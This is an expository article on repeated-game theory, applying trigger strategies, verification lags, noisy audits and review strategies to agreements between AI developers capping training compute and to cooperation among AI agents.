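# Sustaining cooperation among AI agents when verification of behaviour is delayed

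## Repeated cooperation and what verification adds to it

In a repeated game, the same players face a strategic situation many times, and each can base its current choice on what it has learned about the past. Economists and political scientists use such games to explain how parties with no common authority, such as firms in a cartel or states under a treaty, can keep agreements that each would gain from breaking. They explain this by the threat that a party that breaks the agreement will lose the benefits of cooperation from then on. The threat works only if the other parties find out about the breach. Verification covers the ways they can find out, from satellite photographs to audits of a company's records.

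Suppose two AI developers agree to cap the computing power either uses to train a single model. Neither can see inside the other's data centres. An auditor visits both twice a year, so each learns only months afterwards whether the other complied. Both developers prefer both complying to neither complying, but each would do even better by exceeding the cap alone. A developer tempted to cheat has to weigh that gain against the years of cooperation it would put at risk, and consider how long it could cheat before the other responded.

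### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists call the developers' problem a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which a prosecutor invites two prisoners to inform on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and that the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story.

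Each player either cooperates (keeps to the ceiling) or defects (exceeds it). If both cooperate, each earns the cooperation payoff π per period. If only one defects, the defector earns π + g, where g is the temptation gain, and the cooperator earns −s, a loss. If both defect, each earns 0. The numbers in brackets come from an MIT teaching example in Wolitzky (2024), *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*.

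| One player's payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | π (2) | −s (−1) |
| Defect | π + g (3) | 0 (0) |

If the two agents meet only once, defection is better whatever the other does, because it yields 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Both therefore defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. An audit would not change this unless a court or regulator would impose a penalty based on it, because even an instant and perfectly accurate report would come after each agent had made its only decision.

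### Repetition and the trigger strategy

When the parties interact repeatedly, they can respond to a report on past behaviour in later rounds. How much this affects their incentives depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next period's payoff counts relative to this period's. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship ends. A developer that values next year's income at 90% of this year's, and sees a 5% chance that the agreement will be irrelevant by then, has a δ of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. John Nash noted in comments on a draft of Flood's report that a fixed chance of ending and a fixed rate of interest are equivalent in these repeated games.

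The simplest way to use the future as a threat is a trigger strategy: cooperate until a report of defection arrives, then withdraw cooperation. In its harshest form, which the literature calls Grim, the withdrawal is permanent. Suppose both developers follow it and each sees the other's choice before the next period begins. A developer that always cooperates earns

π + δπ + δ²π + … = π/(1 − δ).

A developer that defects earns π + g at once and 0 in every period after that. Cooperation is the better choice when π/(1 − δ) ≥ π + g, which rearranges to

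δ ≥ g/(π + g).

With π = 2 and g = 1, the threshold for δ is 1/3. Defection is worth 3 at any δ. Permanent cooperation is worth 4 at δ = 1/2, so the agreement holds, but only about 2.67 at δ = 1/4, so it fails. No other punishment would lower the threshold, because a player can always secure 0 by defecting and Grim already holds the offender to 0.

With a threshold of 1/3, even a player who discounts the next period by two thirds could still cooperate, but the threshold rises with the temptation to exceed the ceiling. If being the only one to exceed it were worth 8 more than keeping to it, perhaps because the first developer to build a much stronger model would capture most of the market, the threshold would be 8/10. The derivation also assumes that an accurate report arrives within one period, and the required δ rises if the report takes longer.

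In this game the injured party would carry out its threat, because once one side defects for good, defecting is also the other side's best reply. The economist James Friedman built his result on this kind of punishment, a return to the equilibrium of the one-shot game. Harsher punishments also hurt the punisher, so punishers must themselves face punishment if they fail to punish, as Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) explain in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*.

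The threat also works only if there is no known last round. If both developers know that their agreement lapses after the tenth period, both defect in the tenth because there is no future cooperation to lose. They then have no reason to cooperate in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. With a known last round, the only equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is defection throughout. People often cooperate in such games anyway, and Fudenberg and Maskin offer one possible reason. In a long enough game, a small doubt about whether the opponent acts purely on calculated self-interest can make possible the full range of outcomes that an endless game allows.

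### What the folk theorem leaves open

The folk theorem holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Fudenberg and Maskin proved this for two players who discount the future, using punishments that the players would actually carry out. For three or more players, they added a technical condition that makes it possible to reward those who punish.

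The theorem establishes that cooperation is possible but does not guarantee it. Defection in every period remains an equilibrium however patient the developers are, because neither gains by respecting the ceiling if the other will exceed it regardless. Arrangements in which one developer keeps to the ceiling more often than the other can also be equilibria.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people cooperate more when theory allows a cooperative equilibrium, but that many still defect. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas for money, with a known chance of another round in the repeated versions. Among people who had already played the whole repeated game fourteen times, 53% cooperated in the first round when such an equilibrium was possible, compared with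 17% when it was not.

One reason is the loss s, which g/(π + g) leaves out. A player unsure of the other's intentions has to consider what it would lose by being the only one to cooperate. Suppose it thinks the other is equally likely to play Grim or to defect always. Grim is then the better choice only if δ ≥ (g + s)/(π + g + s), a threshold of 1/2 in the example. If δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, the two developers could sustain their agreement once they trusted each other to start, but a cautious one would not start. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that this stricter test, known as risk dominance, predicts behaviour somewhat better, though many people defect even where cooperation passes it. It is therefore risky to rely on an agreement that only just clears the theoretical threshold.

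### Whose patience?

A company's δ depends heavily on its fear of obsolescence. A developer that sees a one-in-five chance each year of dropping out of the race, and discounts money at 10% a year, has a δ of 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73. That is more than enough to sustain cooperation when the threshold is 1/3, but too little when it is 0.8. A developer that is falling behind has less future to protect, and may also have more to gain from one large unauthorised training run.

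States last longer than companies, but their leaders face elections. *Policymakers' horizon and the sustainability of international cooperation* (Conconi and Sahuguet, 2009) models a prisoner's dilemma between two countries and finds that the wish for re-election can discipline leaders so well that cooperation is easier to sustain than it would be between leaders who never left office. A president in a final term, however, is close to the position of a player in a known last round. An earlier version of the paper, Sahuguet and Conconi's *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, found that fully efficient cooperation survives only when leaders can stand again.

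For software agents, it is less clear whose future is at stake. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) points out that an agent may have no unique continuation, because developers can copy it, branch it into several versions or fine-tune it to behave differently. If an agent's choices give no weight to the reputation of its later versions, the threat of losing future cooperation does not deter it, and its δ is effectively zero however long the software runs. Copying may also help cooperation, since Perrault and Wilder note that agents that know they are similar may be able to cooperate without repeated interaction, each predicting that the other will choose as it does.

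Researchers have tried to measure the patience of language models. *EconEvals* (2025) asked models to choose between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years, and estimated the annual interest rate that best fitted their answers. However, the prompt had the model choose on a user's behalf, so the rate may reflect the financial advice it gives more than its own patience. When choosing between sooner and later rewards, most of the models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) did not follow the expected pattern of requiring a larger premium for a longer wait.

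In a repeated game, the experimenter can state the odds of another round. The prompts in *CoopEval* (2026) give an 80% chance, which nominally sets δ at 0.8, but models may not play accordingly. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) raised the chance that a game would end after each round from 10% to 25% and then to 75%. Google's Gemini models grew harsher and at 75% defected unconditionally, as theory predicts. OpenAI's models became more cooperative and ended up cooperating unconditionally. Those models are now old, and Perrault and Wilder warn that even current ones change their behaviour dramatically with the framing of the task. For now, the length of an agent's deployment is a poor guide to its δ, which is better measured by testing the agent in the setting where it will work.

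A patient agent may still escape punishment by changing its name. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) study markets in which an agent can exploit a good reputation to commit one fraud and then return under a new identity. In a simplified version, suppose a defector can resume cooperation after bearing a cost c next period, which includes any trade it loses while rebuilding trust. Defecting gains it g today at a discounted cost of δc, so honesty is worthwhile only if δc ≥ g. The value of future cooperation does not appear in this condition because the defector keeps it. Gatta and colleagues consider a deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct, which raises the cost of defecting but also makes honest business more expensive. The other remedy is to attach the agent's record to the person or company that controls it, so that cooperation depends on the controller's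 patience.

### What players see, and when

The derivation of the threshold assumed that each developer sees exactly what the other did, which theorists call perfect monitoring. Under public monitoring, everyone sees the same noisy signal. Wolitzky's example is a group of firms that cannot observe each other's output but all see the market price, which also moves with demand. Under private monitoring, each player sees a different signal, as when every firm knows only its own sales and must guess whether a bad month means weak demand or a rival's secret discount. For the two developers, perfect monitoring would mean complete and truthful records of every training run. Monitoring would be public if an auditor published one estimate for both to read, and private if each developer relied on its own informants.

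This classification leaves out time, and "poor verification" can refer to four different problems. Suppose one developer begins an oversized run in January and the auditor's report comes out in July. The first problem is the verification lag, which is the time between those dates minus the one period that any player must wait in the basic game. The second is noise, because the auditor may have inferred the size of the run from electricity use and overestimated or underestimated it. The third is that some developers may not receive the report, and a developer that hasn't seen it may mistake a justified punishment for an unprovoked breach. The fourth is the response lag, which is three months if the other developer needs until October to agree on a reply and carry it out.

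The cheating developer enjoys its advantage from January to October, however that time is split between the wait for the audit report and the hesitation after it, but the split matters a good deal to anyone designing the agreement. Better sensors could bring the report forward to February, but the three months of hesitation would remain. A penalty fixed in advance would shorten the hesitation without speeding up the audit.

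Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, describes a general trade-off between patience and the precision of monitoring. Cooperation is impossible when the ratio of a measure of that precision to 1 − δ is very small, and possible when the ratio is large. Players who care a great deal about the future can therefore cooperate even when signals are fairly noisy.

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that quicker reports and greater patience have the same effect on cooperation only under perfect monitoring, where both reduce how much a potential defector discounts the punishment. When signals are noisy, greater patience (a lower interest rate) always widens the scope for cooperation, but releasing accumulated information sooner narrows it if the interest rate is already low. In most later theory, signals arrive immediately. Fudenberg,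 Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, found that players who are patient enough can still cooperate when signals are delayed, provided the delay has a known upper limit.

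## Accurate reports that arrive late

An auditor may need months to reconstruct a training run, even if the findings are accurate. Until the findings arrive, the cheating developer keeps earning the extra g, so cooperation requires more patience than the threshold g/(π + g) implies. We can calculate how much more using the comparison behind the trigger strategy.

### The lag condition

With a verification lag of K periods, a report on period 0 first affects the other developer's choice in period K + 1. The defector therefore collects π + g in each of K + 1 periods and 0 from then on. It has no reason to stop early, because under a trigger strategy one breach ends cooperation just as surely as a long series of them. Its total is

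(π + g)(1 + δ + … + δ^K) = (π + g)(1 − δ^(K+1))/(1 − δ).

Permanent cooperation is still worth π/(1 − δ). It is the better choice when

δ^(K+1) ≥ g/(π + g).

The right-hand side is the old threshold. The left-hand side is the present value of one unit of payoff received when the other side can first respond. In the example with π = 2 and g = 1, the agreement holds as long as a payoff received then is worth at least a third as much as the same payoff now. As before, harsher punishments would not relax the condition.

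A lag also makes it riskier to start by trusting the other side. A developer that cooperates with a determined cheater loses s in each of K + 1 periods instead of one. The risk-dominance test therefore becomes δ^(K+1) ≥ (g + s)/(π + g + s). The table shows the δ each test requires when π = 2, and an extra column covers a developer with a much larger temptation gain.

| Lag K | Cooperation can hold (g = 1) | A cautious player starts (g = 1, s = 1) | Cooperation can hold (g = 8) |
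|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The high figures in the last row are less demanding if periods are short. If a period is a month, K = 11 means that the response comes a year after the breach, and a monthly δ of 0.91 means valuing next year's income at a third of this year's. The developer at risk of dropping out of the race, whose yearly δ was about 0.73, has a monthly δ of about 0.97. That is high enough for every entry in the two columns with g = 1. With g = 8, it is high enough at K = 3 but not at K = 11.

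Because the length of a period is arbitrary, it is often simpler to let time run continuously. Payoffs then accrue at yearly rates, a payoff t years away counts for e^(−rt) of its value, and L is the whole time from the breach to the first possible response. A defector earns (π + g)(1 − e^(−rL))/r, compared with π/r from cooperation, so cooperation requires

rL ≤ ln(1 + π/g).

The discount rate and the lag appear only as a product, so halving the lag helps exactly as much as halving the discount rate. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found the same equivalence under perfect monitoring. The tolerable lag grows only logarithmically as cooperation becomes more valuable. Raising π tenfold, from 2 to 20, extends the tolerable lag less than threefold, from 1.10/r to 3.04/r.

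The developer just described has an r of about 0.32 a year. With g = 1, it would keep to the ceiling even if the response took almost three and a half years, but with g = 8 the response would have to come within about eight and a half months. In the earlier example of an oversized run begun in January, with g = 8, a response in July, when the auditor reported, would have come soon enough to deter the breach, but a response in October would not. L therefore has to include any delay between the report and the response.

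For software agents, the number of transactions may matter more than the time elapsed. If two trading agents' relationship has a 1% chance of ending after each transaction, their δ is at most 0.99 per transaction. With π = 2 and g = 1, a response deters defection only if it comes within 109 transactions. Two agents that negotiate supply contracts may take years to reach that number, but two that exchange data all day may take only minutes, so an overnight audit would be far too slow for them.

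These calculations also assume that a cheater gains at a steady rate and stops gaining when the other side responds. This may be false if a breach produces a lasting lead.

### Alarms that travel through a network

A lag can also arise because reports have to travel between machines. In *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication*, Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) consider two vendors whose security programs run side by side on n servers. On each server, the two programs can share data about threats or withhold it, and each does better by withholding, whatever the other does. The servers become active one at a time, in random order. A program whose counterpart withholds data sends an alarm, which takes up to τ rounds to reach the rest of the network. A vendor that starts to withhold data can therefore exploit the other for up to τ + 1 rounds, as in the lag condition with K =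 τ.

Nobody discounts the future in this model. What limits the future is the number of servers still to come, so the effect of a delay depends on how large it is relative to n. If it is a fraction α of a large number of servers, the condition that Mordo and colleagues derive comes down to

(1 − α)² ≥ g/(π + g),

where π and g have their usual meaning once one subtracts the payoff for mutual defection. The term (1 − α)² has taken the place of δ^(K+1). With π = 2 and g = 1, cooperation survives delays of up to about 42% of the game. It becomes impossible when an alarm needs the whole game to cross the network. Larger networks need not fare worse, because in networks with a few highly connected hubs the delay grows more slowly than the number of servers.

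Mordo and colleagues require only that defection not benefit a vendor on average over the rounds in which it might begin. A vendor that knew it had reached the last few servers could defect there and finish before any alarm arrived. Cooperation in their model therefore depends on vendors not knowing how much of the game remains, which may be hard to ensure when each vendor's agents can talk to one another.

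### Splitting the game into threads

In the prisoner's dilemma, a single report is enough to end cooperation, and each player can punish without help. In other games, the players may have to punish together or forgive after a set time, and some may receive a report earlier than others. Fudenberg and colleagues found a single method that handles all these cases, provided everyone knows that no report takes longer than K periods.

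The players treat the repeated game as K + 1 separate games, called "threads". If each period is a quarter of a year and K = 3, one thread consists of all the first quarters, another of all the second quarters, and so on. When choosing what to do in a first quarter, a developer considers only what happened in earlier first quarters. A breach in the first quarter of one year therefore changes nobody's behaviour until the first quarter of the next year, by which time everyone has received every report about it.

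Within a thread, the players play the original game without any lag, but with K + 1 periods between rounds, so the effective discount factor is δ^(K+1). Cheating in several threads at once brings no extra advantage, because play in one thread does not affect play in the others and the payoffs add up. If an outcome is an equilibrium of the original game for every discount factor above some threshold, it is therefore an equilibrium of the game with lags whenever δ is above the (K+1)th root of that threshold. For the two developers with K = 3, the fourth root of 1/3 is 0.76, the same figure that the trigger strategy gave.

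Fudenberg and colleagues call these delayed-response strategies, because players wait to respond even when a report reaches them early. Without the wait, a player who had not yet received the report could mistake a punishment for a new breach.

The proof requires reports to show when the reported behaviour took place. In one of the paper's examples, two friends who live far apart exchange gifts by post, and the postmark shows which period a gift belongs to. If an audit uncovered an oversized run but could not establish when it took place, the other developer would not know in which thread to respond. The proof also requires a known limit on the lag. If lags can be of any length, some reports will arrive too late however widely the players space the rounds of a thread, and the simple proof fails.

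It also matters that the players face the same game in every period. *Games with Delays* (Berwanger and van den Bogaard, 2015) adapts the threads to games in which the players' choices move them from one state to another, as when one developer's lead over another grows or shrinks. By the time a report arrives, the players may have left the state in which the breach occurred, and there may be no limit on how long they take to return to it. The paper therefore replaces discounted payoffs with measures such as the long-run average, which gives no weight to any finite stretch of play, including everything a cheater earns before the others respond. This makes the theorem of little use for deciding how much delay would be too long for an agreement to hold in a race where the lead keeps changing.

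When the game does stay the same, players who are patient enough can sustain the same agreements under a lag with a known limit as they could without one, because δ^(K+1) approaches 1 as δ does. For players of a given patience, though, a longer lag can still make an agreement unsustainable. Two developers with a δ of 0.6 could sustain theirs at K = 1 but not at K = 2, where the threshold is 0.69. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) also point out in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* that the theorem establishes only that cooperation is possible.

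### The value of one prompt observer

With threads, the slowest report determines the delay for everyone. With three or more parties, this can be much too pessimistic, as an example in *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009) shows. Three players each earn 3 per period if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. A lone defector earns 4. If two defect, they earn 2 each. Anyone who cooperates while another player defects earns 0. Players 1 and 3 see player 2's choices immediately, and player 2 sees theirs, but players 1 and 3 learn of each other's choices one period late.

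If player 1 defects, it earns 4 in that period. In the next period player 2 responds while player 3, who has not yet heard, still cooperates, and player 1 earns 2. After that all three defect and player 1 earns 1. Compared with the 3 per period it would have had from cooperation, player 1 has gained 1 once, then lost 1, and then loses 2 in every later period. Defection does not pay if

1 ≤ δ + 2δ²/(1 − δ), or 2δ + δ² ≥ 1.

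The threshold is therefore 0.414, compared with 1/3 when everyone sees everything promptly. If player 2 had also learned of the defection a period late, the threshold would have been 0.58.

The difference grows with the lag. If players 1 and 3 see each other's choices K periods late, the condition becomes 2δ + δ^(K+1) ≥ 1. The second term shrinks towards zero as K increases, so the threshold for δ approaches 1/2 but never exceeds it. At K = 11, a δ of 0.50 is enough, but if all players had to wait that long, they would need 0.91. Kinateder shows that the limit of 1/2 also holds in larger groups with the same payoffs, provided at least one other player sees each player's choices immediately.

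A single observer helps so much because, in this game, one player's withdrawal is enough to make the breach unprofitable. With only player 2 responding, player 1's payoff falls from 4 to 2, less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating, and it stays below 3 whether or not player 3 ever finds out. If player 1 still earned 3 or more after player 2 withdrew, the limit of 1/2 would disappear, and for any δ below 1, a long enough lag between players 1 and 3 would make defection profitable.

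In an agreement among several AI developers, much would therefore depend on whether the first party to find out can seriously harm the cheater by itself. A chip supplier might manage this by stopping deliveries, but a small competitor that merely resumed its own large training runs probably would not. Where punishment works only if everyone joins in, or leaves the punishers worse off, all players in Kinateder's strategies wait for the slowest report and then act together. Whether cooperation holds then depends on the longest delay, and it makes no difference if one party finds out early.

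### Fixed and random detection times

Many violations come to light at unpredictable times, for example through a whistleblower or a surprise inspection. To calculate how this affects the tolerable lag, we can assume that inspectors discover an ongoing violation at a Poisson rate q and that the other side responds at once. The chance of discovery in any short interval dt is then q·dt, however long the violation has lasted, and the average time to discovery is 1/q.

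For the violator, the risk of discovery works like an addition to the discount rate. Cheating is worth (π + g)/(r + q), and cooperation is worth π/r. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when

q ≥ rg/π,

so the average lag can be as long as π/(rg). This is always longer than the fixed limit of ln(1 + π/g)/r. With π = 2 and g = 1, the random limit is 2/r and the fixed one 1.10/r, which for the developer with an r of 0.32 means an average of about 6.3 years instead of a fixed 3.4. When the temptation is strong the advantage nearly disappears. With g = 8, the developer could tolerate an average lag of 9.4 months instead of a fixed 8.4, so random timing helps least in the cases where the limit is tightest.

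The difference comes from discounting. Suppose a player counts a loss in two years as half as bad as a loss today, and a loss in four years as a quarter as bad. A response that is certain to come after two years then has a weight of 0.5. An even chance of a response immediately or after four years has the same average delay but an average weight of 0.625. It deters more because, compared with the two-year response, the immediate one adds 0.5 to the weight and the four-year one subtracts only 0.25.

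Random timing has this advantage only if the violator cannot work out when it is safe to cheat. If inspectors came either today or in four years, a developer who saw no inspection today could cheat for most of the four years. A constant rate of discovery leaves no safe period, and it deters short violations as well as long ones. A violation lasting a short time dt gains g·dt and carries a q·dt chance of losing future cooperation worth π/r, so deterring it requires the same condition, q ≥ rg/π. The argument also assumes that the reports are accurate and that a late response still takes away the cheater's advantage. If that advantage becomes permanent after a year, the prospect of discovery in the second year does not deter cheating.

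The designers of an agreement usually set the inspection schedule. If each inspection reveals everything since the last, a cheater does best to start right after one, and the lag is then the full interval until the next. Random inspections can be less frequent on average, but they are not necessarily cheaper. If the inspecting body discounts its costs at the same rate r as the developer, then at the limits just given both schedules have a present cost of g/π times the price of one inspection, because the random inspections are fewer but some of them come early. An inspecting body that is more patient than the developer, as a government may well be, saves money by inspecting at random.

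The case for surprise inspections is stronger when inspectors can see only current conditions. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a firm whose income depends on its reputation for quality and a regulator that pays to inspect its current quality. If inspection dates are fixed, the firm has little reason to make an effort just after an inspection and a strong reason just before the next. If the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm working, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random at a constant rate. If it mainly wants information, fixed dates are better, because a random inspection may come when there is little new to learn. When both matter, the best policy is a fixed period without inspections after each visit, followed by random inspections. A visit to a data centre to count the chips in use that day resembles this model, whereas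 an audit of complete records also reveals past conduct.

Nursing homes in the United States behave much as the model predicts. Their inspections are typically unannounced but follow a predictable schedule. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) found that homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, and that patient survival follows the same pattern. Using a model based on these estimates, they calculated that unpredictable timing would increase effort as much as 10% more inspections would, with little loss of information. Unpredictable timing is therefore useful, but it is a poor substitute for a substantially larger inspection programme.

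Variable lags can do harm when reports may be wrong. In *Reputation and Information Lag*, Obara and Bhaskar (2019) study a firm whose customers judge its effort by the quality of its products, which is sometimes poor even when the firm has tried hard. Customers must sometimes punish an honest firm, because otherwise a dishonest one would have nothing to fear. Obara and Bhaskar found that a patient enough firm loses less from these mistaken punishments when the expected wait for the first news is longer. For the same average lag, greater variation brings the first news sooner and so increases the loss. A very patient firm loses 50% as much as it would with immediate reports if every report takes exactly one period, and 57% as much if half the reports arrive immediately and half take two periods.

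## Noisy reports, and when waiting for more of them helps

An auditor who infers the size of a training run from electricity use will sometimes accuse a developer that kept to the ceiling. Like the customers in Obara and Bhaskar's model, the two developers have to act on some of these accusations to deter cheating, even though doing so harms honest developers.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose the auditor publishes one result for the pair of developers each period, either a pass or a fail. A fail has probability p when both comply and a higher probability q when one of them cheats. The likelihood ratio ℓ = q/p measures how strongly a fail points to cheating. The developers continue to cooperate after a pass and end cooperation with probability α after a fail. They can use a public lottery to decide whether to end it.

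Let v be the value of this agreement as an average payoff per period. Losing it costs v in every later period, or δv/(1 − δ) in total. A developer that cheats once gains g and raises the chance of this loss from αp to αq, so cheating does not pay if

α(q − p) × δv/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

Honest developers face the same loss with probability αp in every period. They therefore want the smallest α that still deters cheating, which turns the condition into an equality. False alarms then cost them gp/(q − p) per period, which equals g/(ℓ − 1), and the agreement is worth

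v = π − g/(ℓ − 1).

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce derived this as the best payoff for agreements that treat both players alike. The formula does not contain δ because two effects of patience cancel. More patient developers can punish less often, since each punishment hurts a cheater more, but each mistaken punishment also hurts an honest developer more. As long as ℓ is finite, patience cannot remove the loss from mistaken punishments. Some patience is still necessary, because α cannot exceed 1.

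The table applies the formula to four audits, with π = 2 and g = 1.

| Fails when both comply | Fails when one cheats | ℓ | Cost of false alarms | Best payoff | δ required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 10 | 0.11 | 1.89 | 0.54 |
| 40% | 80% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 20% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 40% | 50% | 1.25 | 4 | no cooperation | none is enough |

The audit in the first row misses half of all violations, while the one in the second row catches 80% of them. The first still supports a much better agreement because it produces fewer false accusations. Cooperation requires ℓ to exceed 1 + g/π, which is 1.5 here but 5 for a developer with a temptation gain of 8.

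The third row matches an example in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), where two firms see only whether the market price is high or low. If the firms don't randomise, their payoffs add up to at most 2, compared with 4 under full cooperation, however patient they are and however they divide the proceeds. They can get slightly more, about 1.04 each, by occasionally defecting at random. The price is low 90% of the time when both firms defect, so occasional defection makes the price more informative about the other firm. But each firm stays willing to randomise only if the agreement fits the exact value of δ, which Cavounidis and colleagues consider a strong assumption.

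### Price wars without a cheat

In the classic application, Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), the firms in a cartel agree to restrict output to keep the price high. As in Wolitzky's example, they see only the market price, so they agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all spend a fixed number of periods producing the larger quantities they would choose without an agreement, then restrict output again. A firm that secretly produces more earns more today but makes such a price war more likely, and the agreement holds when these two effects balance.

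In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows this, so they all know that a low price must be due to weak demand. They start a price war anyway, because if low prices had no consequences, each firm would gain by producing more and the restriction on output would break down. As with Friedman's punishments, once the price war begins, no firm can gain by restricting its output alone.

Green and Porter argue that the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s fitted the model well. In their illustrative figures, which are close to Porter's estimates for that cartel, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks, so the firms spend a fifth of their time punishing one another although none has cheated. In the model, these price wars are part of how a working cartel sustains itself. Economists had tended to read them as failed attempts to form a cartel, and some concluded that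 regulators had no need to intervene. By the model's reasoning, a temporary suspension of an agreement between two AI developers would be poor evidence that either had broken it.

### Punishing only the suspect

The firms in this cartel all suffer together because they cannot tell from a low price who overproduced and cannot penalise one firm alone. Two developers may be able to do better if the auditor publishes a separate result for each.

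Suppose each developer's own audit fails with probability 0.4 if it complies and 0.5 if it cheats, as in the last row of the table, where a joint result allowed no cooperation. The developers now agree that whoever fails pays the other 10. Cheating gains a developer 1 but raises its expected payment by 0.1 × 10 = 1, so it has no reason to cheat. An honest developer expects to pay 4 per period because of false alarms, the same loss that made cooperation impossible before. But it also expects to receive 4 from the other developer's false alarms, so its average payoff is the full 2. It will pay rather than lose the agreement if 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, or δ ≥ 0.83.

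The developer that failed could also compensate the other without money, by staying well below the ceiling for a while and letting the other exceed it. Either way, the punishment moves value from one developer to the other instead of destroying it. But each developer then benefits when the other fails, so neither should have any influence over the other's audit.

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994), by Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, generalises the idea. Its central condition is that a deviation by one player never produces the same probabilities of the public outcomes as a deviation by another. Sufficiently patient players can then come as close as they like to full efficiency, even with noisy signals. A blog post on the paper, *fudenberg levine and maskin* (2010), notes that in most games the condition can hold if there are at least as many public outcomes as the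 two players have actions in total. The two developers have four actions between them, and two separate pass-or-fail results give four outcomes, whereas one joint result gives only two.

Separate results for each developer are not always available. If the auditor measures only the total electricity use of a region where both developers have data centres, or if a leak could have come from either company, the evidence suggests a breach but does not show who committed it. The developers can still reduce the harm from false alarms if they wait before judging.

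### Judging several periods at once

In the earlier joint audit with failure probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the formula gives 2 − 4 = −2 when results are prompt, so the developers are better off without an agreement. Suppose instead that the auditor keeps the results secret for a reporting interval of T = 4 periods, then releases all four together, and the developers end cooperation only if all four are fails.

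If both comply throughout, the chance of four fails is 0.4⁴, or 2.56%. If one developer cheats in a single period, the chance rises to 0.5 × 0.4³, or 3.2%. The ratio is still 1.25, whichever period the developer chooses. A punishment severe enough to deter cheating in the first period therefore also deters it in the second, third and fourth. The developers can use one threat for all four periods, whereas with prompt results they needed a new threat in every period, and each brought its own false alarms.

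One act of cheating raises the probability of punishment by only 0.64 percentage points, so to deter it, the punishment must reduce the cheater's payoff by at least 1/0.0064, or about 156. Honest developers are punished with a probability of 2.56%, so their expected loss is 4. This is the same loss as before, but they now bear it once every four periods instead of every period, so it averages about 1 per period and leaves them a payoff of about 1.

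If a developer cheats in all four periods, the chance of four fails rises by 3.7 percentage points to 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. This is more than four times the increase from cheating once, while the developer gains at most four times as much. A punishment that deters one violation therefore also deters a series of them.

For any reporting interval, the same reasoning gives a payoff of

v = π − [(1 − δ)/(1 − δ^T)] × g/(ℓ − 1).

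As δ approaches 1, the fraction in square brackets approaches 1/T. So for very patient players, releasing signals every T periods divides the loss from false alarms by about T, which is Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce's result. But a run of T fails becomes extremely rare as T grows, so the punishment has to be enormous, and only a very patient player values future cooperation enough for losing it to be that severe.

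| Reporting interval T | Payoff for very patient players | δ required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | no cooperation | none is enough |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.990 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.994 |
| 8 | 1.50 | 0.9998 |
| 12 | 1.67 | 0.999993 |

The developer from the earlier examples that discounts at about 0.32 a year has a monthly δ of 0.97, which is too low for any row of the table. If it could get results of the same quality every week, its δ would be 0.994 per period, just enough for T = 4.

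Waiting for an unbroken run of fails wastes evidence, because it treats three fails out of four the same as none. A longer interval with a less extreme test does better. Suppose the auditor releases results every 50 periods, and the developers may end cooperation if at least 24 of the 50 are fails. Honest developers average 20 fails and reach 24 about 16% of the time. With δ = 0.994, the developers need to end cooperation after only about four in five of these bad reviews to deter cheating, and their average payoff is almost 1.5, compared with 1 under the four-period rule at the same δ. Game theorists call such arrangements review strategies.

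### Why the results must stay secret

Pooling works only if the developers do not learn the results before the interval ends. With T = 4, an honest pair has a 60% chance of passing the first audit. If they learned that they had passed, they would know that four fails in a row were no longer possible, and both could cheat for the rest of the interval without risk.

Obara (2005), in *Folk Theorem with Communication*, describes this difficulty for players who each collect private evidence and reveal it at the end of a block of periods. A player who realises midway that punishment has become unlikely will start to cheat. The agreement could prevent this with a punishment harsh enough to deter cheating even after good news, but the expected loss from false alarms would then rise again and cancel the gain from pooling.

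Either of the two developers could therefore learn the interim score before the auditor publishes it, by reconstructing the result from its own electricity meters. A long interval gives it more time to do so. The auditor could make the scores harder to guess by choosing at random which measurements to count and keeping the choice secret until the review.

### Good news and bad news

So far, pooling has helped because it let the developers use one threat several times. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found another reason quick reactions can do harm. This reason depends on the kind of event players observe.

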